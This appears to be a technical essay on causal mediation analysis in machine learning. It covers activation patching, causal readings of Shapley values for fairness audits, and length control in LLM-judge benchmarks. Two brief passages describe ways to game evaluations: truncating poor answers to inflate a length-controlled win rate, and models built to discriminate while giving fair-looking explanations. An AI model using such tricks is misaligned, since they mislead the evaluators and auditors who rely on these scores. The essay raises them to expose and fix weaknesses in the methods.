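VanderWeele lists four assumptions behind the usual estimates of natural effects:

1. The analyst has adjusted for all common causes of X and Y.
2. The analyst has adjusted for all common causes of M and Y.
3. The analyst has adjusted for all common causes of X and M.
4. X does not affect any of the common causes of M and Y.

The total effect requires only assumption 1, and a controlled direct effect requires assumptions 1 and 2. Randomising X satisfies 1 and 3 but not 2, because M is not randomised. VanderWeele discusses a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in which a regression made antidepressants look harmful and the direct effect of therapy look larger than its total effect. This was probably because people in harder circumstances were more likely to be taking antidepressants.

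Assumption 4 becomes less plausible the more time passes between the treatment and the mediator. This is a problem for attribution to training data, because text from early in training can change many things about a model before anyone measures its knowledge, and some of them will affect both that knowledge and the final answers.

If C stands for the common causes that the analyst has recorded, the natural effects come from this formula:

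E[Y(x, M(x'))] = Σ_{m,c} E[Y | X = x, M = m, C = c] · P(M = m | X = x', C = c) · P(C = c)

For the natural direct effect, the analyst averages the outcomes of treated cases at each value of the mediator, then weights these averages by how common each value is among the *untreated*. The 32% above is 0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 72%. This method requires treated cases with every mediator value found among the untreated. If M = X exactly, as in the first interaction example, no treated case has M = 0, so no amount of observation would reveal Y(1, 0).

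When assumption 4 fails, researchers often turn to interventional effects. Instead of M(x'), each case gets G(x'), a random draw from the mediator values of cases with X = x', sometimes within groups that share the same background variables. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses these definitions:

Interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

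Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

Randomized interventional effects suit a planner who could change how a mediator is distributed across a population but could not give each member its own alternative value. They are less suited to finding a mechanism. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) shows that, without stronger assumptions, the indirect version can be non-zero even if no individual has an indirect effect.

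Suppose there are two equally common kinds of prompt. In the first, the medical text makes the model recognise the danger (M goes from 0 to 1), but the answer is bad regardless. In the second, M stays at 0 with or without the text, although the answer would be good if M were 1. The text therefore improves no answer through M. But the interventional indirect effect is 0.25, because a random draw from the treated mediator values is 1 half the time and is assigned to a prompt of the second kind half the time.

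Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, apply interventional effects to neural networks, with human-readable concepts as the mediators. In one of their motivating examples, a bird classifier activates "has red plumage" for every cardinal, but its prediction depends on the crest. They split the total effect into a direct part, one indirect part per concept, and a remainder for dependencies among the concepts. They also train the network so that swapping in a different value for an absent concept leaves the output unchanged. In their network, the input can reach the output only through the concepts, so the direct part is zero by design. The result therefore describes the network they built around the original model, and the original model may work differently inside.

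### The two-worlds objection

The formula for natural effects also requires that, within each level of C, Y(x, m) be independent of M(x') even when x and x' differ. Assumptions 1 to 4 imply this condition only under some interpretations of a causal graph. The condition relates a case's outcome with treatment to its mediator without treatment, and these two never occur together in the same case.

Suppose half of a group of patients carry an unmeasured gene. Without a particular drug, carriers have high blood pressure, non-carriers have low blood pressure, and nobody recovers. With the drug, each patient's blood pressure is high or low at random. Treated carriers recover only if theirs is high, and treated non-carriers only if theirs is low. If doctors could give the drug and keep each patient's blood pressure where it would have been without it, everyone would recover, so the natural direct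 effect is 1.

If we reverse the rule, so that treated carriers need low blood pressure to recover and treated non-carriers need high, the natural direct effect becomes 0. Every trial of the drug and of blood pressure would still give the same results as before, with half of the treated patients recovering at either level of blood pressure and none of the untreated. The formula gives 0.5 in both cases. Robins and Richardson construct an example of this kind, in which a hidden cause affects the mediator only without treatment and the outcome only with it. The formula would give the wrong answer there, and no experiment on the treatment and the mediator could reveal the error.

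Much of the dispute is about what a causal graph means. Pearl treats a graph as a set of equations with independent noise, so a graph without the gene rules the gene out, and one can check the independence condition by looking at the arrows. On the weaker reading that Robins has used, a graph implies only what experiments on its variables could confirm. The data then limit the natural direct effect to a range, sometimes a narrow one, but don't give a single estimate. Didelez prefers effects that an experiment could measure and calls the practical usefulness of two-world effects "mysterious".

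Pearl defends natural effects on the grounds that people make decisions that depend on them. A drug company may want to remove an ingredient that causes headaches, and needs to know whether the drug would still work once patients stopped taking aspirin for them. Robins and Richardson accept that this is a real question, but point out that the company would be changing the drug, not the aspirin. They use cigarettes as their example. If nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in tobacco affects blood pressure, then E[Y(1, M(0))] is the heart attack rate among people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. Once such cigarettes exist, a trial can check the predicted rate.

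Didelez recommends looking for such separable effects, in which one component of a treatment acts through the mediator and another bypasses it. A trial with four groups can then test every combination. A developer could split medical text in a similar way, training on the facts alone, on the advice about what to do alone, on both, and on neither. If the advice turns out to teach some facts too, the split no longer matches the natural effects, but the four results are still useful for choosing data. But splitting the treatment doesn't solve ordinary confounding. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) finds that when the mediator and outcome have unmeasured common causes, the tightest limits on separable effects are the same as the known limits on natural effects.

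### Why a trained network escapes the objection

Robins and Greenland noted that one could observe Y(1, M(0)) by withholding the treatment, recording the mediator, returning each subject to their state before the experiment, and then treating them with the mediator set to the recorded value. But people can't return to an earlier state. They showed that even a crossover trial, in which each person spends time both with and without the treatment, cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions.

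A trained network does go back, because running it leaves its weights unchanged. Activation patching, which copies the activation M(x') from a run on one input into a run on another input x, therefore gives Y(x, M(x')) without any assumption about independence between worlds. Confounding is no obstacle either, since the researcher sets both the input and the mediator. Even the effect that defeated the analyst with the vocabulary variable is computable, by passing L(1) along one route and L(0) along the other. (If the network picks its words at random, the researcher can compare their probabilities.)

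Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the importance of a network component as a natural indirect effect. For a component e, an input x and an altered input x_corr, the score is

S = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

This is the version from the untreated state, if the original input counts as untreated. They note that many earlier studies did the reverse, starting from the altered input and restoring the original activation, which gives the version from the treated state, apart from its sign. If a component interacts with the rest of the network, two teams that patch in opposite directions can therefore disagree about it without either having made a mistake.

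They computed the exact score for every connection in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task of identifying the indirect object in short narratives. The scores varied a great deal between inputs of the same type. Each score is exact for its pair of inputs, but an average over the task is an estimate from a sample. Exact scores also need two runs per connection and input, so researchers often use faster approximations, which add further error.

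### Why training data escape it only partly

A developer can also train a model twice from the same saved initial weights, once with the medical text and once without. This gives both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same starting model, whereas a doctor can't observe both outcomes for the same patient. The obstacles are mainly practical, starting with the cost of the extra training runs.

Training is also random. Its outcome depends on the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently. Fixing the random seed only partly helps, because leaving out documents changes which other examples the model sees together, so there is no unique "same run without the medical text". M(0) is then one draw from the values the mediator might have had. If a developer averages over many draws without pairing the runs, the result is closer to an interventional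 effect than to a natural one.

Setting the mediator is also harder. A researcher can overwrite an activation while the model is running, but knowledge is spread across weights that keep changing as training continues. Researchers have tried blocking a representation during training, but the rest of the network can adapt.

An easier method is to move activations between the two models after training. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this with their model trained on bad medical advice. Restoring the original late-layer activations produced an 11.8-point gain, so the natural indirect effect of the bad advice through that layer, measured from the treated state, was −11.8 points. Measuring it from the untreated state would require copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the original model. The result could be quite different if the layer interacts with other changes from fine-tuning.

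## Should an input feature get credit for what it does through other features?

The choice between total and direct effects comes up again when explaining a single prediction by its input features. Suppose a bank's model reads an applicant's postcode but not their race, in a city where race strongly affects where people live. Race then has no direct effect on the model's output, but it may have a large total effect through postcode. Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among input features, may or may not give race any credit, depending on how the analyst fills in the features that the calculation treats as unknown.

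### Dividing a prediction among features

Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953 to share out a team's earnings among its members. For a model f, the features are the team and the prediction is what they earn together. The calculation has three steps:

1. For every set S of features, work out v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. If S is empty, this is the average prediction. If S contains every feature, it is the actual prediction.
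2. Put the features in some order and reveal them one at a time. A feature's contribution is the change in v when its turn comes.
3. Average each feature's contributions over all possible orders.

For n features, this gives

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. With only two features, there are two orders, and the formula becomes

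φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

The shares always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. A feature that never changes v gets a share of zero, but a feature the model ignores can still get credit, because a feature can change v even if the model never reads it.

### Filling in the unknown features

A model needs a value for every input, so the first step requires a rule for the features outside S. There are three common rules:

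| Version | Where the unknown features come from | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The whole population, whatever the known features are | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] |
| Conditional | Cases that have the same known features | E[f(X) ∣ X_S = x_S] |
| Causal | The population that would exist if someone set the known features | E[f(X) ∣ do(X_S = x_S)] |

All three versions give the same result when the features are independent. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) developed ways to estimate the conditional version, because the usual software approximated it by assuming independence. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the causal version.

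The word "interventional" can refer to more than one of these. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, use it for marginal values, as do many others. The intervention they have in mind is on the numbers someone feeds into the program, which leaves the other inputs alone. Causal values also come from an intervention, but on the person or thing the numbers describe, so other features may change in response. Heskes and colleagues chose the name "causal" because "interventional" was already taken. (Neither has much to do with the interventional effects of mediation analysis, which use random draws of a mediator.)

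### Direct and indirect parts

Heskes and colleagues split each contribution in two. Take one order, and let S be the features revealed before feature i and R the features that come after it. When x_i is revealed, the contribution is the sum of these parts:

Direct: E[f(x_S, x_i, R) | do(x_S)] − E[f(x_S, X_i, R) | do(x_S)]

Indirect: E[f(x_S, x_i, R) | do(x_S, x_i)] − E[f(x_S, x_i, R) | do(x_S)]

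In the direct part, feature i is set to its actual value, x_i, while the later features keep their previous distribution. In the indirect part, feature i stays at that value and the later features shift to the distribution that x_i produces. This resembles a natural direct effect plus a natural indirect effect from the treated state, except that the later features are drawn at random instead of taking the values they would have in a particular case.

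Marginal values cannot contain an indirect effect, whatever the model or causal graph. To compute them, the analyst always draws R from the same population, regardless of what has already been revealed, so the two terms of the indirect part are identical and cancel.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a model reads two features, X and M, but outputs only the value of M. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are linearly related with a correlation of 0.8. We want to explain the model's prediction of 1 for a case with x = 1 and m = 1. The average prediction is 0, so there is 1 unit of credit to divide between X and M.

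Once M is known, the output is known, so v(M) = v(X, M) = 1 under every rule. Only v(X) differs, and the formula for two features reduces to

φ_X = ½v(X)

φ_M = 1 − ½v(X)

Under the marginal rule, knowing X does not change M, so v(X) = 0. Under the conditional rule, cases with x = 1 have an average M of 0.8, so v(X) = 0.8. Under the causal rule, v(X) depends on the causal direction. If X causes M, setting X to 1 raises M to 0.8 on average, so v(X) = 0.8. If M causes X, setting X does not change M, so v(X) = 0.

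| | Credit if X causes M | Credit if M causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | X 0, M 1 | X 0, M 1 |
| Conditional | X 0.4, M 0.6 | X 0.4, M 0.6 |
| Causal | X 0.4, M 0.6 | X 0, M 1 |

Only the causal row depends on the direction of the arrow. If X and M instead have a hidden common cause and neither affects the other, causal values again give X nothing, while conditional values still give it 0.4. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, explains the conditional value as the average of what X would get under two opposite assumptions. If we assume that X causes M and give X full credit for its effect, X gets 0.8. If we assume that M causes X, X gets 0.

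Even when X causes M, its causal Shapley value is only half its total effect of 0.8. In half the orders, M comes first, and with M fixed, X can't change anything. The calculation therefore adjusts for the mediator half the time. Anyone who wants the total effect of X should report v(X) − v(∅) under the causal rule, without averaging over orders.

Another option, proposed in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), is to use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Here it gives X 0.8 and M 0.2. But the result can depend heavily on the assumed order. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each feature 0.25. If the analyst assumes that one feature precedes the other, the asymmetric values are 0 for the earlier feature and 0.5 for the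 later one, even though neither affects the other.

The choice of version also matters in practice. Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. With marginal values, temperature got almost all the credit on both days. With causal values, the season also got credit, and the explanations differed because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. In the two-feature example, a warm winter day would be x = −1 and m = 1, with causal values of −0.4 for season and 1.4 for temperature.

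### The case against crediting features the model never reads

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal values are the right ones for explaining an algorithm. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program. The true features may affect one another in complicated ways, but the entered numbers don't, since one can type in a different age without changing the income field. So we can say what happens when one input changes and the rest stay fixed without any causal knowledge of the outside world. In their example, a model outputs its first feature and ignores its second, and the two features always have the same value (0 or 1, equally often). When both are 1, conditional values give each feature 0.25.

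Merrick and Taly (2019) make the same point in *The Explanation Game* with a moving company that hires only men. Its model reads two features, whether an applicant is male and whether they lift well, but the recommendation depends only on the first. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women, none of whom lift well. The model scores every man 1 and every woman 0, so the average score is 0.9. For a man who lifts well, marginal values assign the whole difference of 0.1 from the average to his being male. Conditional values assign 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, because everyone in this population who lifts well is a man. An auditor who saw the conditional values might conclude that the company cares about strength as much as gender, when it doesn't consider strength at all.

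### Proxies

The opposite complaint is that marginal values do not capture discrimination that works through another feature. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used zip codes, which are closely linked to race in a segregated city. Such a lender would pass a standard audit of direct influence.

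We can test this on the moving company by reversing its model so that it uses only lifting ability. We assume that gender affects lifting ability and that nothing else links the two among applicants. Half of all applicants lift well, so the average score is 0.5. A woman who doesn't lift well scores 0, so there is now a shortfall of 0.5 to explain.

| | Model reads only gender (man who lifts well) | Model reads only lifting (woman who doesn't) |
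|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Gender 0.10, lifting 0 | Gender 0, lifting −0.50 |
| Conditional | Gender 0.05, lifting 0.05 | Gender −0.25, lifting −0.25 |
| Causal | Gender 0.10, lifting 0 | Gender −0.25, lifting −0.25 |

Marginal values identify which input each model uses, but in the second company they don't show that women do worse because of their gender. Conditional values show this effect, but they understate the first company's open discrimination by half. Causal values work well for both companies, as long as the assumed causal graph is right. If gender and lifting were linked only because of who chose to apply, the causal value for gender in the second company would be zero.

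Adler and colleagues proposed a different audit. They change the other features as little as possible until they can't be used to predict the protected feature, then measure how much accuracy the model loses. In a test on artificial data, a decision tree used only feature A, while B was twice A and C was minus A. Removing A in this way cut accuracy from 100% to 50%, and removing B or C cut it to 53%. The audit therefore finds proxies, but it doesn't distinguish features that cause the output from copies of those features. If B is only a by-product of A, changing B in the world would not change the tree's output.

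Giving gender credit in the second company doesn't settle whether the company is being unfair. Lifting may be a legitimate requirement for the job, in which case gender's effect through lifting is permissible. Frye and colleagues tested a way to separate permissible effects from others, using invented university admissions data in which gender affected the choice of department and some departments were harder to get into. In the fair version, gender affected admission only through department, and 62% of men and 38% of women got in. In the unfair version, men also got more referrals, which nobody recorded, and the rates were 64% and 36%. The researchers trained a model on each version and revealed department before gender, so that gender got credit only for what it added once department was known. That credit was zero in the fair version and positive in the unfair one.

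This deliberately adjusts for a mediator, department choice, which is right here because the question is about effects through the remaining routes. As with any such adjustment, an unrecorded common cause of department choice and admission could bias the result.

### Impossible inputs

Marginal values also mix features from different people, which can produce combinations that never occur. In census data, the calculation may combine "never married" with "husband". A model has had no training on such cases, so its output there may be arbitrary. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this matters in an artificial task with a known right answer. Each case had 20 features that normally agreed with one another, and in outliers the first five disagreed with the rest. The model detected every outlier, but marginal values failed to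 rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest, because mixing features had created new outliers. Conditional values made far fewer mistakes.

In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then continued training with a penalty for depending on the input for sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people, but the marginal value for sex fell to zero. A network can keep its predictions without depending on that input because other inputs, such as "husband", indicate a person's sex. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

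The marginal value of zero was correct, because the new network had stopped relying on that input. But anyone who concluded from it that the network had stopped treating men and women differently would have been wrong. Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. Kumar and colleagues describe how other researchers built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones used to compute the explanation, so that the explanation looks fair.

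Rozenfeld still prefers marginal values, arguing that strange inputs are a practical problem we can partly fix, whereas using conditional values means mistaking correlation for causation. That criticism of conditional values is correct in the two-feature example when M causes X. But causal values can also involve strange inputs, because when M causes X, the causal rule sets X and draws M from the whole population, as the marginal rule does.

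### Which features are in the calculation

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22, and they point out a further problem. If the data in the two-feature example also contain an exact copy of M that the model ignores, then under the conditional rule X matters only when it comes first among three features. Its share falls from 0.40 to 0.27, and M and its copy get 0.37 each, even though the model's predictions and the relationship between X and M haven't changed. An auditor could therefore make a protected trait look less important by adding redundant columns.

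Causal values avoid this problem if the copy is a consequence of M. Setting the copy changes nothing else, so the copy gets no credit and X keeps its 0.4. But causal values also depend on which features are included. Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, considers a model that predicts cancer from whether someone smokes, which depends partly on their genes. If the analyst adds the genes of the person's parents to the graph, the parents' genes take some of the credit, and the shares of the person's own genes and of smoking change. This happens because Shapley values divide a fixed total, so the size of each share depends on how many other features share the credit. A feature's total effect doesn't depend on which other features are included.

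### The model and the world

Much of the dispute goes away once we separate two questions. Basu distinguishes "Why did my model predict a person has cancer?" from "What caused my model to predict a person has cancer?" Basu means the first to cover only a feature's direct effects on the model, and the second to also include its effects through other features.

The first question is about a function, so answering it doesn't require knowing what causes what outside the computer. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if a sensor sent a wrong reading needs the effect of changing that input alone, so marginal values are suitable. The strange combinations of inputs may even be relevant, because a broken sensor can produce them.

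The second question is about the world that supplies the inputs. A regulator might want to know whether applicants would have got different decisions if their race had been different. The answer must include the effects of race through postcode, income and everything else it influences. Working these out requires a causal graph of people's lives, which neither the model nor its training data can supply. A marginal value of zero for race can't answer the question, because race would get that value in any model that doesn't take it as an input.

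Conditional values measure how much learning a feature's value should change one's guess about the output, so they answer neither question. They are useful for other purposes, such as deciding which data to collect. Frye and colleagues describe them as reflecting a feature's information content. But a feature can be informative about a prediction without having any effect on it. Conditional values can give an analyst reason to suspect that a model uses a proxy, but the analyst then has to investigate how the features are related.

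### Explaining one decision

Researchers have since questioned whether even causal Shapley values are suited to explaining a single decision. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects women outright. Alice has bad credit, but it plays no part in her rejection because the bank never checks it. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and almost certainly rejected her anyway, so the total effect of her gender is close to zero.

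Their method scores a feature by testing whether the outcome would persist if the feature kept its actual value and change if it didn't. It averages the results of many versions of this test, some of which hold mediators at their actual values. In a version of the example with some randomness, changing only Alice's gender would get her the loan 4.5% of the time. If no test holds a mediator fixed, her credit scores higher (0.240) than her gender (0.210). When some of the tests hold fixed whether she failed a credit check, gender (0.263) scores higher than credit (0.199).

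So controlling for a mediator can help identify which route was active in a particular case. The resulting score is not the chance that Alice would have got the loan as a man, which is still 4.5%, and it depends on how often the analyst chooses to hold each mediator fixed. The method also needs a complete causal model that can simulate what would have happened to Alice, whereas causal Shapley values need only a graph and data to estimate the relevant distributions from.

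### Reporting an attribution

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed 105 works on attribution and concluded that no method is free of assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution along with the result. They also warn that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

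A study that credits a feature for what it does through other features should report at least which rule filled in the unknown features' values, which population those values came from, and which features shared the credit. Saying "SHAP values" is not enough, because different programs under that name have used different rules. If the claim is about the world, the study should also give its causal graph and show how the credit changes when a doubtful arrow is reversed. In the two-feature example, reversing one arrow reduces X's credit from 0.4 to zero.

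## Should an evaluator's preference for long answers be controlled away?

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, and many of these judges favour longer answers. A common correction is to estimate how the judge would have decided if the answers had been equally long. Length is a mediator, so the correction deliberately removes part of a model's effect on its score. That makes sense if the extra words are padding. If they add something useful, the corrected score leaves out real quality. The regression usually used for this correction can do this even when the judge has no bias towards length.

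### Length as a mediator

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. The model under test and a fixed baseline model both answer every instruction. A language model acting as judge reads the two answers to each instruction, in random order, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The tested model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

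Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They call length a confounder in some places and an undesirable mediator in others. If the cause is which model wrote the answer, only the second term is correct:

model → length → judge's preference

The model also affects the judge's preference through everything about the answer other than its length. The benchmark determines which model writes each answer before any answer is written, so length can't influence that choice and can't be a confounder. Every model also gets the same instructions, so the raw win rate is already an unconfounded total effect. The length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing the model while holding the difference in length at zero.

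### The regression

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression with a model term, a length term and an instruction term. With a fixed baseline, it simplifies to

P(tested model wins) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · γ_x)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. ΔL is the tested answer's length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline. The researchers estimate γ_x once from all the models, then fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each tested model, so that adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the others' scores.

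They then set the length term to zero and average the predictions:

Length-controlled win rate = 100 · E_x[logistic(θ + ψ · γ_x)]

If the length term for an instruction were 0.6 and the other two terms added up to 0.4, removing the length term would lower the predicted chance of winning from 73% to 60%.

The researchers include the instruction term for precision. It may also reduce bias, because a hard instruction can affect both the difference in length and the judge's preference. The answer's content can also affect both, but the regression has no term for it.

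### What the correction changed

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had a raw win rate against its own ordinary answers that ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on the prompt. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%.

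| Model tested | Raw win rate, concise → verbose | Length-controlled, concise → verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 15.8% → 22.0% |

The gap nearly vanished for Mixtral. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew from 5.4 to 6.2 points, although it shrank relative to the scores. The remaining gaps could come from leftover length bias, or the concise answers could really have been worse.

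The correction moved one GPT-4 version, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places on the leaderboard. The new ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The regression also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's poor answers down to a few characters and leave the good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the poor results to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty for large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards. The penalty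 hardly affected honest entries and reduced the length-controlled win rate of the manipulated answers to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw rate.

### When the longer answer contains more

The main objection to length control is that a better answer may be longer because it contains more. Someone who describes chest pain to a chatbot may be better off with an answer that also lists the signs that mean they should call an ambulance.

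The regression can penalise such an answer even if the judge is fair. Suppose the judge counts only useful points. The tested model makes on average one more useful point than the baseline, and this difference has a variance of 1 across instructions. The difference in length is the difference in useful points plus a difference in padding, which has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the useful points.

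If someone made the answers equally long by adding or removing padding, the tested model would keep its whole advantage of 1. But half the variation in length comes from useful points, so a linear regression of the judge's score on length has a slope of 0.5. It predicts an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at equal length, even though the judge had no bias to remove. If the amount of padding never varied, length would track useful points exactly, and the predicted advantage would be zero. This is overadjustment, because the content that earns the better model its score also makes its answers longer. Someone could exploit the same weakness to raise a model's adjusted score by cutting off its poor answers, which makes length depend on quality.

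How much this matters depends on why judges favour long answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, concluded that length affects win rates mainly because longer answers contain more information. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. But such repetition is easy to spot, so this experiment doesn't rule out a preference for subtler padding.

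*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested padding and completeness separately. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so the correct verdict was a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Some judges therefore reward padding as well as completeness, and a length correction that suits Llama 3.3 could be wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.

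Ordinary comparisons of long and short answers can't separate a preference for length from a preference for fuller content. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical question ranked by the same judge, and found that answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. The longer answers may have been padded, or they may have covered more of what a patient needs to know.

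A more informative answer isn't always better, either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images favour informative answers even when those answers are wrong. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on the original data, where the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

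### Does agreement with human voters settle it?

Supporters of length control can reply that they want to measure quality at equal length, not total quality. A user can change the length of a model's answers with a short prompt, so it seems odd for a model's rank to depend on its default length. This is a reasonable target, but the lengths could be made equal in several ways: an editor could remove padding, the model could write a shorter answer, or the baseline model could write a longer one. Hu and colleagues' benchmark, AdapAlpaca, uses the last approach, comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. Dubois and colleagues' regression doesn't specify how the lengths would become equal, and the different ways may give different results.

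The higher correlation with human votes, which supporters can also cite, can't show that a score has isolated quality at equal length. The Arena votes that Dubois and colleagues used measure a total effect, which includes people's own response to length. On another leaderboard based on human votes, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. People may like length for its own sake, or the longer answers may have been better.

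The higher correlation suggests that the judge gave length too much weight compared with human voters, but it doesn't show that the right weight is zero. Some developers may also have tuned their models to AlpacaEval's preference for length, in which case the correction improved the ranking by undoing the effect of that tuning. The improvement is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.07. Even with a high correlation across 38 models of very different ability, the corrected ranking could be badly wrong about a single model whose answers are long for good reason.

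### Rewriting the answers instead

Researchers can measure the effect of length alone by changing an answer's length while keeping its content the same. Some have done this with reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices between them. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, so if the reward model favours length, the language model learns to be wordy.

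The correction that takes less work is again a regression. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, accuracy rose by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. But the method assumes that true quality doesn't vary with length on average, which is the point in dispute.

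Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers either to change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler, or to change the content but keep the length, for example by replacing details. They counted a pair of answers as length-biased if more than half of the rewrites that kept the meaning reversed the reward model's choice. This happened in 47% of 49,861 pairs. The figure would probably be lower for answers in general, because they selected pairs in which the preferred answer was longer.

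They then trained reward models on the rewritten pairs. In Arena comparisons where people had preferred the shorter answer, one reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. This shows a weaker preference for length, but it does not show that the model judges quality better, since a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. On the first version of RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%, its accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%.

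The language model trained with this reward model provides better evidence. Its answers were 45% shorter than those of a model trained with the original reward model, but its *raw* win rate on AlpacaEval was higher (32.6% versus 28.5%). A judge's preference for length would have pushed its raw win rate down.

In the fair judge example, rewriting would give the correct advantage of 1 because it changes the padding and keeps the useful points. It therefore comes closer than regression to a controlled direct effect, but only if content and length can be separated. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that each rewrite kept the meaning, but this check could miss the loss of one important warning.

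Sometimes the user wants an answer of a particular length. If someone asks for a summary of under 100 words, a 300-word answer is worse because of its length. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu et al., ICLR 2026) therefore trains a reward model to distinguish a preference for an answer's meaning from a requirement about its length.

### What leaderboards do now

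Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, gives each model a strength β and estimates the chance that model A beats model B as logistic(β_A − β_B). In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extended this formula with terms for differences in length and use of headers, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most. With these controls, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The researchers acknowledged that longer answers may be better, for instance when they explain the reasoning behind a solution, and said randomised trials were needed.

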